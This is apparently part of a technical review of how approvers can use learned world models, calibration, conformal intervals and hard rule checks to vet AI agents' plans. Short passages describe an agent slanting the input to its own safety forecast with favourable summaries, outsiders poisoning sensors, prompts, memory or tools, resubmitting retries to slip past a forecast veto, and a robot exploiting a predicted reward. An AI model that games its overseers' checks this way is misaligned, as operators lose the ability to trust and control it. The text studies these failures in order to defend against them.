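Several papers from 2026 report this kind of measurement. *Imagine to Act* predicts the next screen of an app. *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* compares language models that fill in text in any order with those that write it from left to right. *PatchWorld* tests programs and language models in seven text environments.

| Model | Measure | Early | Later |
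|---|---|---|---|
| Screen predictor in *Imagine to Act* | Quality score | 70.71 at step 1 | 48.84 at step 10 |
| Any-order language model | State checks passed | 96.8% up to step 5 | 91.7% after step 25 |
| Left-to-right language model | State checks passed | 96.1% up to step 5 | 89.4% after step 25 |
| Language model in *PatchWorld* | Word overlap with the real text, from 0 to 1 | 0.64 at step 1 | 0.59 at step 5 |

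The decline is mild for text but steep for screens. The middle rows give pass rates at each stage, so they are a poor measure of how often whole runs pass. Even if the pass rate stayed at 96.8% and failures were independent, only 44% of 25-step runs would pass every check.

One remedy is to record the state separately from the predicted text, so that small wording errors don't compound. The best programs in *PatchWorld* do this. Their forecasts degraded less over five steps than those of other programs, although their final score of 0.58 was no higher than the language model's. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to return regularly to observed evidence, as in the earlier procedure of carrying out one step at a time.

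Language models may be especially weak at keeping track of causes. *World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on maintaining the state of a world as a story continued. Every model scored lowest on checking causal relations, and scores fell as the benchmark removed ready-made structure.

Long rollouts can still be useful for training. In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026), longer imagined rollouts produced better robot policies within the range tested. Such training can help even when the imagined details are wrong, but an approver relies on those details to judge a plan.

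### Plans that look good because the model is wrong

The forecast for the plan that scores best tends to be too high, as in the earlier example of ten plans, and the error grows with the number of plans compared. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, and the model's forecast for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The plan with the best forecast will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. With 1,000 plans, it will be overrated by about 3.2.

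Plans usually differ in quality, which makes the problem less severe. If their true quality also has a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 100 plans will appear about 3.5 better than average. The search is still worthwhile, but the approver should expect only half of that advantage to be real.

A model's errors are rarely this random. They tend to be largest where data is scarce, and a planner can keep returning to the same error. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot that finds a movement that earns a high predicted reward without completing its task, and repeats it.

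With this fault, chosen plans turn out worse than forecast, while plans picked at random turn out about as forecast. An approver can check for it by running some of each in a test environment and comparing the results with the forecasts. The approver can also widen the search from 10 candidates to 100 and then 1,000. If the winning plan's forecast keeps improving but its real result doesn't, the extra search is mostly finding plans whose forecasts are too optimistic.

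One remedy is an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. The models tend to disagree more where data are scarce, so the approver can add a penalty for disagreement. Suppose five models put the chance of an outage under plan C at 1%, 1%, 1%, 2% and 15%, and all five put it at 5% under plan D. Plan C has the lower average, 4%. But if the approver adds one standard deviation to each average, plan C's score rises to about 10% and plan D's stays at 5%.

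Parmar describes three forms of this pessimism from reinforcement learning. MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL divides states into known and unknown, and penalizes entering the unknown ones. COMBO makes the estimates of long-term value conservative without measuring uncertainty.

Agreement among an ensemble's models is weak evidence if they all learned from the same records. Small ensembles also work poorly over long rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes the usual five models as inadequate for such rollouts and uses 100. It also uses no explicit penalty, so pessimism isn't the only possible approach.

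A penalty counts against anything unfamiliar. A company that has always patched its servers by day would have few records of patching at night, and a pessimistic score might rule out night patching for that reason alone, though it is the safer plan. A small trial at night would be better than a permanent penalty.

### Disasters missing from the records

An event that ruins one run in 2,000 has a 61% chance of never appearing in 1,000 recorded runs. A model trained on those runs may never predict it, yet if the model made no other errors, it would still be right in 99.95% of new runs. Every model in an ensemble trained on the same runs would probably make the same mistake. The approver can spot this problem when a failure that engineers know is possible doesn't occur in any rollout, however many are run.

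To test for such gaps, the approver needs a list of possible failures, drawn from incident reports and the people who maintain the system. Engineers can then stage each failure in a test copy of the system and give the model the state just before it. They should report the share of staged failures for which the model raised its estimate of danger separately from its overall accuracy, which mostly reflects ordinary days.

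Sometimes a model receives the evidence it needs but discards it. In their survey, Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in a fact that determines which action is safe. Training a model mainly to predict reward does little to make it retain that fact. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) likewise argues that an accurate and visually realistic model can miss evidence that should change the current action. For example, a household robot's model might predict the next image almost perfectly but fail to keep track of a small flame under a pan.

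### Conditions that have changed

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model learned from and those in which it makes forecasts. The model can then be confident and wrong, because its confidence reflects the conditions it learned from. In an example from *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026), a world model's forecast relied on a setting that was common on one automated build service but missing from the machine at hand. As a result, a clean-up command deleted system files instead of project files.

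A model trained on the records can also make wrong forecasts when the system hasn't changed. Suppose the server company's engineers have only taken machines out of service during quiet hours. In the records, servers are then out only when demand is low and overloads are few. A model that doesn't receive demand as an input could predict that removing a server is safe at noon, when demand is high.

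*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026), a June 2026 assessment from the University of York, is mainly about how far a world model's forecasts can be trusted. Zou distinguishes learning that two things occur together from knowing what happens when somebody changes one of them. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know how the risk changes when visibility or the sensors get worse. Zou argues that current world models predict well but usually don't include the assumptions, uncertainty bounds, causal links and operating limits behind a safety claim.

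The assessment presents an argument but no measurements, and it introduces York's own proposal for causal world models. Its distinction still matters to an approver, who is always asking about a deliberate change. To test a forecast of such a change, engineers can hold the state fixed, vary only the action, and compare the forecasts with the results of deliberate trials. If they took a server out of a test system at randomly chosen hours, the false link with quiet periods would disappear.

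Zou's other concern is whether the conditions assumed during testing still hold, and checking this requires monitoring. An out-of-distribution alarm scores how much the current state and action differ from the training data and stops the forecast when the score passes a threshold. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) sets the threshold from the scores of held-out cases. A simple version would use the highest score from 99 ordinary cases, so that the next ordinary case would have at most a 1% chance of setting off the alarm.

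If an alarm has a 1% chance of going off wrongly at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm over 50 steps is 39%, so people may start to ignore the alarm. It also checks only the inputs, so it would miss a disk fault that no monitor reports.

### Inputs that someone can influence

A forecast depends on the description of the starting state, and the agent seeking approval for its plan may have written part of that description. It may have chosen which logs to include or summarized its earlier steps too favourably. Outsiders can also influence the world model's input. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) lists sensors, prompts, memory and tools among the routes they can use, and warns that a world model becomes a target once people trust it as a safety checker.

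An approver can reword the history, remove the agent's comments and run the model again. If the forecast changes even though nothing relevant has, the wording or the comments probably influenced it. A safer test is to build the starting state from monitors that the agent can't write to, then compare the resulting forecast with the one based on the agent's own account.

Parmar tested how long one altered input affects a rollout by slightly changing the first observation given to a small recurrent network and leaving the later ones alone. After one step, the disturbance was 2.26 times as large as in a network without memory. After two steps the ratio was 1.01, and after five it was 0.02. The ratio started at 0.65 and fell more slowly in a different design, and it started at 0.03 in a test version of DreamerV3.

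In these results, the effect of a single bad input mostly disappears within a few steps, although Parmar treats them as support for the idea that it can persist through a rollout. Total reward over 30 steps changed by 0.0009, on a total of about −0.51. The networks were also toys or test versions. A false fact about the starting state, such as a backup that doesn't exist, could do much more damage than a small numerical disturbance, but the experiment didn't test this.

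### Checking the stated probabilities

A model is calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. To check this, the approver groups past forecasts by probability and counts how often the predicted event happened. If the model gave 200 plans a 2% chance of an outage, about four should have led to an outage. Anything from one to eight would be unremarkable, but twelve would be strong evidence that the model understates the risk.

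That range is wide. If the true risk were 4%, twice the forecast, the expected number of outages would be eight, and the check would still miss the error more often than not. Calibration is therefore hardest to establish for the rare events that worry an approver most.

A calibrated forecast can also be useless. In the server example, the chance of an overload was 84% by day and 0.2% by night. If half of all plans ran by day, a model that gave every plan a 42% chance would be calibrated but wouldn't distinguish day plans from night plans. The approver should check calibration separately for day and night, and for any other condition that could affect the choice between plans.

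Refusing plans also limits what can be checked. If the approver turns down every plan with a forecast risk above 5%, nobody learns whether those forecasts were right. Running some of the refused plans in a test environment would supply the missing outcomes.

### An interval built from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around its next forecast. It doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be accurate, though an inaccurate model will produce a wide interval.

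Suppose an engineer has 99 cases held out from training and wants an interval that contains actual demand 90% of the time. The engineer calculates the absolute difference between forecast and actual demand for each case, then sorts the 99 errors from smallest to largest. The interval's half-width is the 90th smallest error, since (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that error is 50 requests a second and the forecast for tonight is 220, the interval runs from 170 to 270, below the limit of 300 with one server out. A daytime forecast of 290 gives an interval of 240 to 340, which extends above the limit, so an overload is possible.

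The method assumes that the 99 old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The assumption fails if the new case differs systematically from the old ones, as it would on the day of a giveaway.

Choosing a plan by its forecast can also make the prediction interval unreliable. In the earlier example of 100 equally good plans, a 90% interval extends 1.645 on either side of the forecast, and each forecast has a 5% chance of being too optimistic by more than that. The planner proposes the plan with the highest forecast, which is the most overoptimistic one because the plans are equally good. Its interval therefore contains the true value only if none of the 100 forecasts is too optimistic by more than 1.645. The chance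 of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, compared with 90% for a plan picked at random.

The simplest fix is to calibrate on plans the planner chose. If the company has 99 past occasions on which the planner picked the best of 100 plans, the forecast errors on those 99 chosen plans give a valid interval for the next one, as long as the planner and its conditions stay the same.

Often those outcomes don't exist yet, because the planner is new. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, reweight the old cases instead. A case with state s and action a gets the weight

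w(s, a) = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] × [π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)],

where d is how often each state comes up and π is the probability of choosing the action there. Cases that will be three times as common under the new planner count three times as much when the engineer picks the cut-off error. If the new case carries more than 10% of the total weight by itself, a 90% interval becomes infinitely wide, which is a reasonable answer when almost nothing in the records resembles the new case.

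Mittal and Gupta tested this on 192 one-step movements by a real robot arm, using an unmodified published world model. The model's errors were larger for larger movements. They drew calibration cases mostly from the small movements and test cases mostly from the large ones, and made this imbalance progressively stronger. The table shows how often intervals intended to cover 90% of outcomes did so.

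| Shift towards large movements | Ordinary intervals (%) | Reweighted intervals (%) | Effective number of calibration cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2 | 90.3 | 500 |
| Mild | 81.6 | 90.6 | 366 |
| Moderate | 69.0 | 91.8 | 175 |
| Strong | 55.0 | 90.9 | 73 |

Reweighting restored coverage, but under the strong shift it left the equivalent of only 73 cases out of 500. Capping the weights at five raised that number to 125 and lowered coverage to 83.8%.

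The experiment tested the method under favorable conditions. Mittal and Gupta created the shift themselves, using a formula their estimator could reproduce, and drew both calibration and test cases from the same 192 movements. The method also assumes that the same action in the same state still has the same range of results, and that the old records include every kind of case the new planner will produce. A search through thousands of plans could easily find one with no counterpart in the records.

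Plans with several steps need a further change, because five separate 90% intervals all hold only 59% of the time if their errors are independent. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) gives each calibration rollout a single score and obtains a bound that covers every sampled step at once. In the server example, the engineer would record the largest error in each of 99 runs and take the 90th smallest. This requires the runs to be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on one another.

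Even a valid interval guarantees coverage only on average. If nine plans in ten run at night with 93% coverage and the tenth runs by day with 63%, overall coverage is 90%. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) addresses this by calibrating a learned model according to local conditions, which requires enough cases from each condition.

The same method can limit how often the model misses a disaster. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), a robot switches to a safe fallback if the predicted chance of spilling a bottle reaches a threshold. The threshold is based on the probabilities that the model gave to recorded spills before they happened. With 19 recorded spills, for example, the threshold could be the lowest of these probabilities. If the next spill is exchangeable with the others, there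 is at most a 1 in 20 chance that the model will give it a lower probability and the robot will fail to switch to the fallback.

Nineteen examples of a failure are much harder to collect when the failure is a lost customer database than when it is a spilled bottle, and an approver who wanted to catch 99% of such losses would need 99 examples. For severe harms, the examples have to come from test copies, so the guarantee depends on whether failures in the copy resemble real ones.

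### What published benchmarks measure

Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026) finds no existing benchmark adequate for judging safety-critical use, although an approver choosing a model will probably look at benchmark scores first. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) explains part of the reason. A benchmark supports claims about the published task, model and settings, but it typically leaves out distribution shift, live permissions and changing interfaces. Controlled experiments with physical machines typically leave out rare hazards.

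Some benchmarks for robot world models score how convincing the predicted video looks. *World Model for Robot Learning* argues that realism is neither necessary nor sufficient, because a convincing video can still break the physical rules that a controller depends on. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), another survey, reports that world models can systematically violate physical laws and safety constraints. More useful benchmarks check whether the prediction responds correctly to the action and obeys physics, and whether a robot using it succeeds.

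*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that leading models performed near chance on multi-step prediction in ENACT, a benchmark set in physical scenes, while people remained highly accurate. The survey also concludes that a model can be accurate without being useful. In the Task2Quiz benchmark, agents' success fell sharply as tasks got harder, but the accuracy of their answers to questions about the environment changed much less.

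A realistic forecast can also mislead its reader. Parmar warns that people may give a detailed simulation more authority than a plain classification, and that trust built on average performance adjusts slowly to rare failures. This warning draws on older research into automation, so the size of the effect for world models is unknown. A forecast video of a robot safely setting down a plate should at least appear next to the model's record on cases where the plate fell.

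*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests understanding more directly. Its benchmark, AutumnBench, has 129 tasks, three for each of 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules, and a memorized routine is little help with these tasks. The participant first explores a world freely, with no goal or reward, and then faces one of three tasks: choosing the hidden part of a final picture from six options, noticing when a rule changes, or reaching a target arrangement.

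Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with five language models: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and Qwen3-235B. The human score was higher in every environment and on every type of task. Using more computing power helped the models in only 25 of the 43 environments.

The comparison favours people somewhat. The human score on each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, meant to represent an engaged participant, while each model had one attempt. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may do much better.

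How the models explored is probably more informative than the size of the gap. People used about an eighth of their actions to restart the world and another eighth to wait and see what happened. No model used more than 7% for the two combined, and in 31 of the 43 environments, Claude never restarted. People also tended to repeat similar actions after a restart, as one would to test an idea. When evidence in the test contradicted a rule a model had learned earlier, the model often kept to that rule.

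An approver could use this design to test a forecasting model. An engineer might reduce each machine's capacity from 100 requests a second to 80 in a copy of the server system without telling the model, give it a few hours of traffic data from the copy, and ask again about taking one server out at night. With three servers running, the system can now handle 240 requests a second instead of 300, and the chance of an overload at any one step has risen from 0.0004 to about 0.09. A model that still gives the old figure has not adjusted to the change, even if it scored well on last month's records.

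## Combining the forecast with the exact check

The approver now has a verdict from the exact check, a forecast, and some evidence of how far to trust the forecast. Together they lead to one of four decisions.

| Exact check | Forecast | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Any | Refuse the plan and send the agent the counterexample |
| Passes | Good and trusted | Run the plan and compare each prediction with what happens |
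| Passes | Bad and trusted | Revise the plan or choose an alternative |
| Passes | Untrusted, whether good or bad | Make an observation, take a small reversible step, or ask a person to decide |

A plan doesn't pass if the solver runs out of time, because the solver hasn't ruled out a violation. A forecast is good if it stays within a limit the approver set beforehand and compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing. It is trusted if the model is calibrated for cases like this one and nothing suggests conditions have changed.

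The first row can be justified even when it seems too strict. Suppose the agent proposes taking two servers out at once on a holiday night, when forecast demand is only 90 requests a second. The remaining two can handle 200, and patching would take half as long. But the plan breaks the rule that three servers must stay in service. The company may have made that rule because machines sometimes fail, and a failure that night would leave one server to run the site. A model trained on traffic records wouldn't include that risk. If the rule is too strict, the people responsible for it can change it for all future plans once they know why it was made.

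### Applying the table to the two server plans

Plans A and B both pass the exact check. Plan A, the daytime plan, has at least a 0.37 chance of an overload even on the most favourable assumption about demand. That is far too high, and plan B is the obvious revision. Its forecast risk is 0.002, so plan B runs if the approver trusts the model.

Suppose the engineers disagree about how much night-time demand varies. Some say the standard deviation is 30 requests a second and others say 50. The higher figure would raise the risk of plan B to about 0.09. The forecast is then untrusted, so according to the table the agent should make an observation. Just before the agent takes server 1 out, the monitor shows demand of 210. If demand in one step has a correlation of 0.9 with demand in the next, the expected value for the next step is 209, with a standard deviation of 13 if the first group is right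 and 22 if the second is. Either way, the chance of demand exceeding 300 is below 1 in 10,000. The agent can go ahead with server 1 and take a new reading before each of the others.

If the monitor had shown 270, the two risk estimates would have been 0.002 and 0.045. The disagreement would still have mattered, and the agent should have waited.

A small reversible step can provide information that no monitor shows. The agent could take server 1 out of service for five minutes without patching it, see whether the other three can handle the load, and put it back. Some actions, such as deleting the old database after a move, have no reversible version. A person should decide those when the forecast is untrusted, but they need to be told what is still unknown, such as whether last night's backup finished. With only the plan and an unreliable forecast, a person may do no better than the program.

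### Predicting a fact or going to check it

Observations take time, so an agent has to choose which facts to check. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) proposes a rule for this choice. In one example, a household agent must cool an apple and put it in the microwave, but it doesn't know where the apple is or whether the microwave is open. It starts with several candidate plans, each with a list of facts that must be true for it to work.

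The method keeps observed facts and predicted facts in separate stores. For each missing fact, a world model gives a probability μ that it is true and an uncertainty σ between 0 and 1. The agent goes and checks the fact if

|μ − 0.5| < ε or σ > τ,

where ε and τ are fixed thresholds. In words, it checks when the prediction is close to a coin toss or the model is unsure of it. Otherwise, it stores the prediction and drops any candidate plan that conflicts with it.

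Predictions can eliminate a plan but can't approve one. Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier requires that every precondition has been observed or follows logically from observed facts. Each prediction also uses only observed facts as input, so one guess can't support another. If the verifier is sound, Qu proves that the chance that the chosen plan is feasible is at least

1 − Σ ε(p),

where the sum covers every fact p that the agent checked and ε(p) is the largest chance that the check gave the wrong answer. With five checks that are each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 95%.

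The world model's errors don't appear in this bound, but they can still make the agent discard a good plan. A plan counts as feasible if its preconditions hold and it reaches its goal, regardless of side effects.

On 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, Qu's method succeeded 98.7% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the best earlier agent, WALL-E 2.0, a difference of about half a task. On ScienceWorld's science experiments, it scored 61.36 on familiar tasks and 58.62 on unfamiliar ones. WKM, which predicts missing facts without checking them, scored 60.12 and 54.75. The gain was larger on unfamiliar tasks, as expected if checking helps most where predictions are weakest, but two comparisons can't establish that.

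The ablation on ALFWorld says more about which part matters.

| Version | Failure rate (%) | Planning rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2 | 3 |
| Without the rule for when to check | 4 | 5 |
| Without the verifier | 9 | 6 |

The verifier contributed more than the rule for choosing what to check did. Success started at 88% and reached about 98% only after three or four rounds of learning from failures, so an approver shouldn't expect 98% from a new agent. Despite the paper's title, Qu doesn't report the number of checks. He describes a variant that checks every missing fact but gives no results for it, so we can't tell how many checks the predictions saved.

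The verifier treats every precondition alike, however little depends on it. An approver could instead compare costs, and ask for a check when

q × L > c,

where q is the chance that the fact is false, L is the loss from acting on it if it is, and c is the cost of checking. If there is a 2% chance that a backup is missing and the loss would be $50,000, a check is worth up to $1,000. If a robot expects a spoon in the left-hand drawer and a mistake costs ten seconds, it may as well open the drawer.

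Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *OntoAct*, tested a similar idea on agents that repair hidden faults in simulated factories. Their verifier marks each condition as true, false or unknown, and blocks an action when a condition is false but not when it is unknown. However, a repair that depends on a diagnosis can go ahead only when current readings confirm every condition of that diagnosis. Until then, the agent can keep inspecting machines.

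In 36 medium-sized factories, agents using this method repaired 83.3% of faults and averaged 2.4 unsuccessful repairs per factory. The next best method repaired 66.7% and averaged 11.9. Even with the extra inspections, agents using this method took fewer turns on average, 19.4 compared with 31.7. Lee and colleagues built both the benchmark and the method, so an independent test would be useful. The result supports inspecting before acting, but it isn't evidence about learned forecasts, because the method relies on current readings instead of rollouts.

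### Simplex and shielding

Long before language models, engineers paired a capable but unproven component with a simple proven one. In the Simplex architecture, which Sha described in 2001, a decision module monitors the system and switches control to a verified fallback when the system nears the edge of its safe region. Grosvenor and colleagues trace how others later applied the pattern to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

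The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Suppose the fallback for the website is to put the missing server back, which takes two minutes, and demand never rises by more than 10 requests per second within a minute. Demand can then rise by up to 20 requests per second before the fallback takes effect. Three servers can handle 300, so the module has to switch at 280. By day, demand is above 280 about 63% of the time, so the module would keep interrupting the patching. At night, demand is above 280 only about 0.4% of the time. The guarantee no longer holds if demand rises faster than 10 per minute, as it could during a giveaway.

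Shielding is a related technique from reinforcement learning. A shield either removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it. The original shields use a formal model to determine which actions could lead to a violation. For example, while server 1 is out of service, the shield would remove the option of taking server 2 out of service.

Later versions replace the formal model with a learned one. The shield simulates the next few steps and intervenes if too many rollouts end in a violation. This makes shielding possible where nobody can write down the transitions, as with the robot described earlier that switches to a fallback when it predicts a spill. But because this shield depends on an estimate, it can't enforce the first row of the decision table as a shield based on a formal model does. It can only help with the other rows.

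### GURU: proposals, vetoes and a validated reference

GURU extends the Simplex pattern from a single controller to a hierarchy of agents. Learned models generate proposals, a rules engine can reject them, and a validated reference (a solver, simulator or algorithm that people have tested for a stated use) determines the final decision. Grosvenor and colleagues work for MSBAI, which builds GURU. The software is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily repeat the results.

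The best-tested application simulates the flow of air around aircraft. A language model translates the engineer's request into records with explicit types and units. Predictors trained on earlier successes and failures then propose settings for the flow solver and for the mesh, the grid of small cells on which it works. The rules engine checks units, ranges and mesh quality, and runs an SMT check where several constraints interact. Depending on how serious a violation is, the engine blocks the action, lowers the proposal's rank, starts a fallback or calls a person. The open-source solver SU2 then runs the simulation, and the result counts only if it passes SU2's convergence test.

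In 100 simulations of unfamiliar aircraft, with one attempt each, 74 converged. An earlier version of the system had a convergence rate of 0.75%. Replacing the mesh generator, a conventional tool, with a better one raised the rate to 39.22% even with randomly chosen settings, which was slightly more than half of the total improvement. Learned settings accounted for the rest.

In another test, a predictor gave a simulation a 0.90 chance of success, but the simulation diverged. The mistake only wasted one run, because the solver's result overrides the prediction.

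A validated reference changes the second row of the decision table, so that a plan with a good forecast goes to the reference for confirmation instead of running straight away. Many software agents have no equivalent of a flow solver, although a test copy of the company's servers would come close. GURU has the same difficulty in one of its applications, where agents operate a program that displays simulation results, and the reference consists of running the command and scoring the outcome. That works for changing the colour of an aircraft on a screen, but it wouldn't help anyone decide whether to delete a database, because the check itself would delete it.

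Grosvenor and colleagues cite an ablation from their earlier work to show how much the rules contribute. It used 312 aircraft surfaces, averaged results over three repetitions, and measured the share of the surface where the mesh was fine enough to capture the thin layer of slow air next to the aircraft. Switching off the symbolic constraints lowered that share from 98% to 85%. Removing the learned JEPA representations lowered it by 23 points, and removing the reinforcement-learning planner by 18 points.

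All three parts evidently helped, though the constraints helped least on this measure. The team hasn't repeated the test with the current mesh generator. Mesh quality is also a poor measure of safety, and the ablation doesn't count the harmful actions that the rules stopped.

### Five ways to spot a dangerous conjunction

GURU also screens satellites for conjunctions, in which two objects in orbit pass close to each other. The catalogue holds about 34,420 objects, which gives roughly 500 million pairs. Geometric tests first discard pairs whose orbits can't meet. Physics software calculates the paths of the rest, and a learned model helps identify the most serious cases.

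Grosvenor and colleagues compared five learned methods for recognizing conjunctions serious enough to require an emergency report. They trained each method for 1,000 steps, with 96 examples per step, and repeated the training with ten random seeds. The data came from 3,898 real reportable events plus generated examples. The table shows each method's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of serious events found. A perfect score is 1.

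| Method | What the team trained | Mean F1 | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GURU's JEPA | Small classifier on a fixed encoder | 0.628 | 0.008 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Whole language model | 0.622 | 0.029 |
| PatchTST | Whole time-series model, from scratch | 0.621 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Whole language model | 0.603 | 0.021 |
| Chronos-2 | Small classifier on a fixed encoder | 0.577 | 0.004 |

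The top three scores differ by less than the variation between seeds, as Grosvenor and colleagues acknowledge. Their more convincing result is that JEPA's score was steadier than those of the language models. The budget was equal, but GURU's encoder had already learned from tens of millions of windows of orbital data, while PatchTST had to learn everything in 1,000 steps. Both language models are very small by current standards.

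Grosvenor and colleagues conclude that the trustworthy design "gives up nothing in accuracy". The experiment can't support this conclusion, because it compares five learned classifiers with one another. It doesn't compare systems with and without a rules engine and validated physics.

None of the scores is high in absolute terms. If its precision and recall were equal, the best method would miss 37% of serious events, and 37% of its alarms would be false. Used as a filter, it would discard the missed events before the physics software could process them. GURU avoids this by using geometry to discard pairs and physics to calculate miss distances and collision probabilities. But the design also calls for a ranked list of alerts. If an operator has time for only the first twenty, the ranking determines which alerts get examined, even though it has no formal authority.

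### What GURU does today and what is planned

Grosvenor and colleagues are unusually open about which parts don't exist yet.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| A flow solver that decides which aircraft simulations count | Working, with measured results |
| Satellite screening | First three stages run, risk scoring is in refinement, and the final ranking agent comes next |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs, with a fallback, on every agent | Prototypes in several applications, but not on every agent |
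| Minimum distance between aircraft as a verified limit | Not yet in place |
| Physics-based gate for commands to a small nuclear reactor | Research target |

The reactor is the most demanding case. In the design, a learned model proposes a rotation of the drums that control the reactor's power. About 100 physics simulations, each using a slightly different version of that rotation, then test whether the reactor stays within its limits on temperature and reactivity (how far it is from a steady chain reaction). If it doesn't, a conventional protection system takes over and alerts the human supervisor. A simplified controller exists in simulation, but the gate that would reject dangerous commands has not been built.

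### Comparing predictions with observations

A plan that has passed both tests can still go wrong while it runs. Soteria's monitor stops a tool call that would break a rule, but demand can rise well above the forecast before any rule is broken. To catch this, the approver records the predicted state and its range before each step and compares them with the observed state afterwards.

Suppose the forecast for the night is 200 requests a second with a standard deviation of 30. About 95% of readings should fall between 141 and 259, so a single reading of 240 is unremarkable, but four in a row are more worrying. If the errors were independent, an average that high would occur less than once in 200 sets of four. Readings a minute apart are rarely independent, so the company should set the threshold using complete runs from past nights.

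A surprising reading can matter even when it looks safe. A reading of 110 leaves plenty of spare capacity, but it is three standard deviations below the forecast and could mean that customers can't reach the site.

The agent also needs to be able to stop safely, which it can't do halfway through installing a patch. Here the exact check can help the forecast by proving in advance that the plan has a permitted route from every state back to four working servers. Qu's agent similarly stops and plans again when a new observation contradicts a precondition of its remaining steps.

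GURU uses the gap between prediction and observation to detect anomalies. A satellite in undisturbed orbit is fairly easy to forecast, so a large error may mean it has fired its engines. In the reactor design, a large error would suggest that conditions had become unfamiliar, so the learned model's proposals would become ineligible and the most cautious limits from the validated physics would apply.

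The evidence that prediction error is the best signal is weak. Grosvenor and colleagues trained a JEPA on normal records from a small reactor, then introduced faults in the temperature sensors, heat removal and power. They compared four anomaly scores from the same encoder. The most reliable was the distance from the current state to the nearest normal examples, which did better than prediction error. The faults were artificial, and they call the experiment a sanity check, but the distance score is still worth trying in such a monitor because it is simpler and doesn't need a forecast.

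### When most alarms are false

One objection to using forecasts as a veto is that they would stop many harmless plans. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 plans are harmful, and the forecast flags 90% of the harmful plans and 5% of the harmless ones. That gives 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 15% of alarms are correct. If the agent improves until only 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, fewer than 2% of alarms will be correct, even though the forecast still flags the same percentage of each kind of plan.

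Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on the costs. If a harmful plan costs $50,000 and delaying a harmless one costs $200, the 9 correct alarms save $450,000 and the false ones cost about $10,000. The veto would then be well worth having, as long as people didn't start ignoring it. If each delay cost $10,000, the veto would cost more than it saved.

A better response to an alarm is to examine the plan more closely. The company could run the 59 or so flagged plans in a test copy of the system. If that test also detects 90% of harmful plans and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and its errors are unrelated to the forecast's, it will reject about 11 plans, 8 of them harmful. About three quarters of the rejections are now correct. However, the two tests together miss about two in ten harmful plans, while the forecast alone missed one.

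GURU checks its satellite alerts differently, by repeating each detection about 30 times with small changes to the measurements and showing the operator how often the result changes. This identifies alarms that depend on measurement noise, but not errors in the model itself, which would be present in every repetition.

Retries make harmful plans more likely to get past the forecast. If an agent submits eight versions of a harmful plan, and the forecast has an independent 10% chance of missing each one, there is a 57% chance that at least one gets through. Retries don't weaken an exact check, because a version that breaks a formula fails every time the agent submits it. The approver should therefore limit retries after a bad forecast more tightly than retries after a failed check, and should look at what changed between versions.

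### Why a good forecast can't make up for a broken rule

If expected benefit and a penalty for breaking a rule are combined into a single score, enough expected benefit can outweigh even a large penalty. In GURU's simulations of aircraft teams, for example, the controller weighs the distance between aircraft against other factors. Between two versions of the trained system, the share of simulated missions that succeeded rose from 56.1% to 69.5%, while the share with a collision rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. Grosvenor and colleagues say that separation needs to become a hard limit with an independent check.

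Hard limits also have drawbacks, as the holiday-night plan for two servers showed. They should therefore be few, and should only rule out outcomes, such as collisions, that nobody would accept in exchange for other benefits.

A forecast is still useful alongside a hard limit. GURU describes a constructed encounter between an aircraft and falling debris, in which DAIDALUS, a collision-avoidance algorithm from NASA, was used to keep the aircraft at least 2 kilometres away horizontally or 500 metres vertically. DAIDALUS turned the aircraft in response to the debris, but the aircraft still came too close at some moments. When a planner first compared possible turns with the debris's future path, the aircraft kept its distance. This was one artificial case, and the planner had perfect knowledge of where the debris would go, but it shows how a validated algorithm can act too late when it only reacts.

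### Goals that must hold at all times

Sifakis (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*. He distinguishes transient goals, which an agent achieves once, such as parking a car, from invariant goals, which it must maintain continuously, such as avoiding collisions. He argues that reinforcement learning can help with transient goals but can't account for invariant ones, because it optimizes an average result. Even after long training, an agent may break a constraint in a state it has never encountered.

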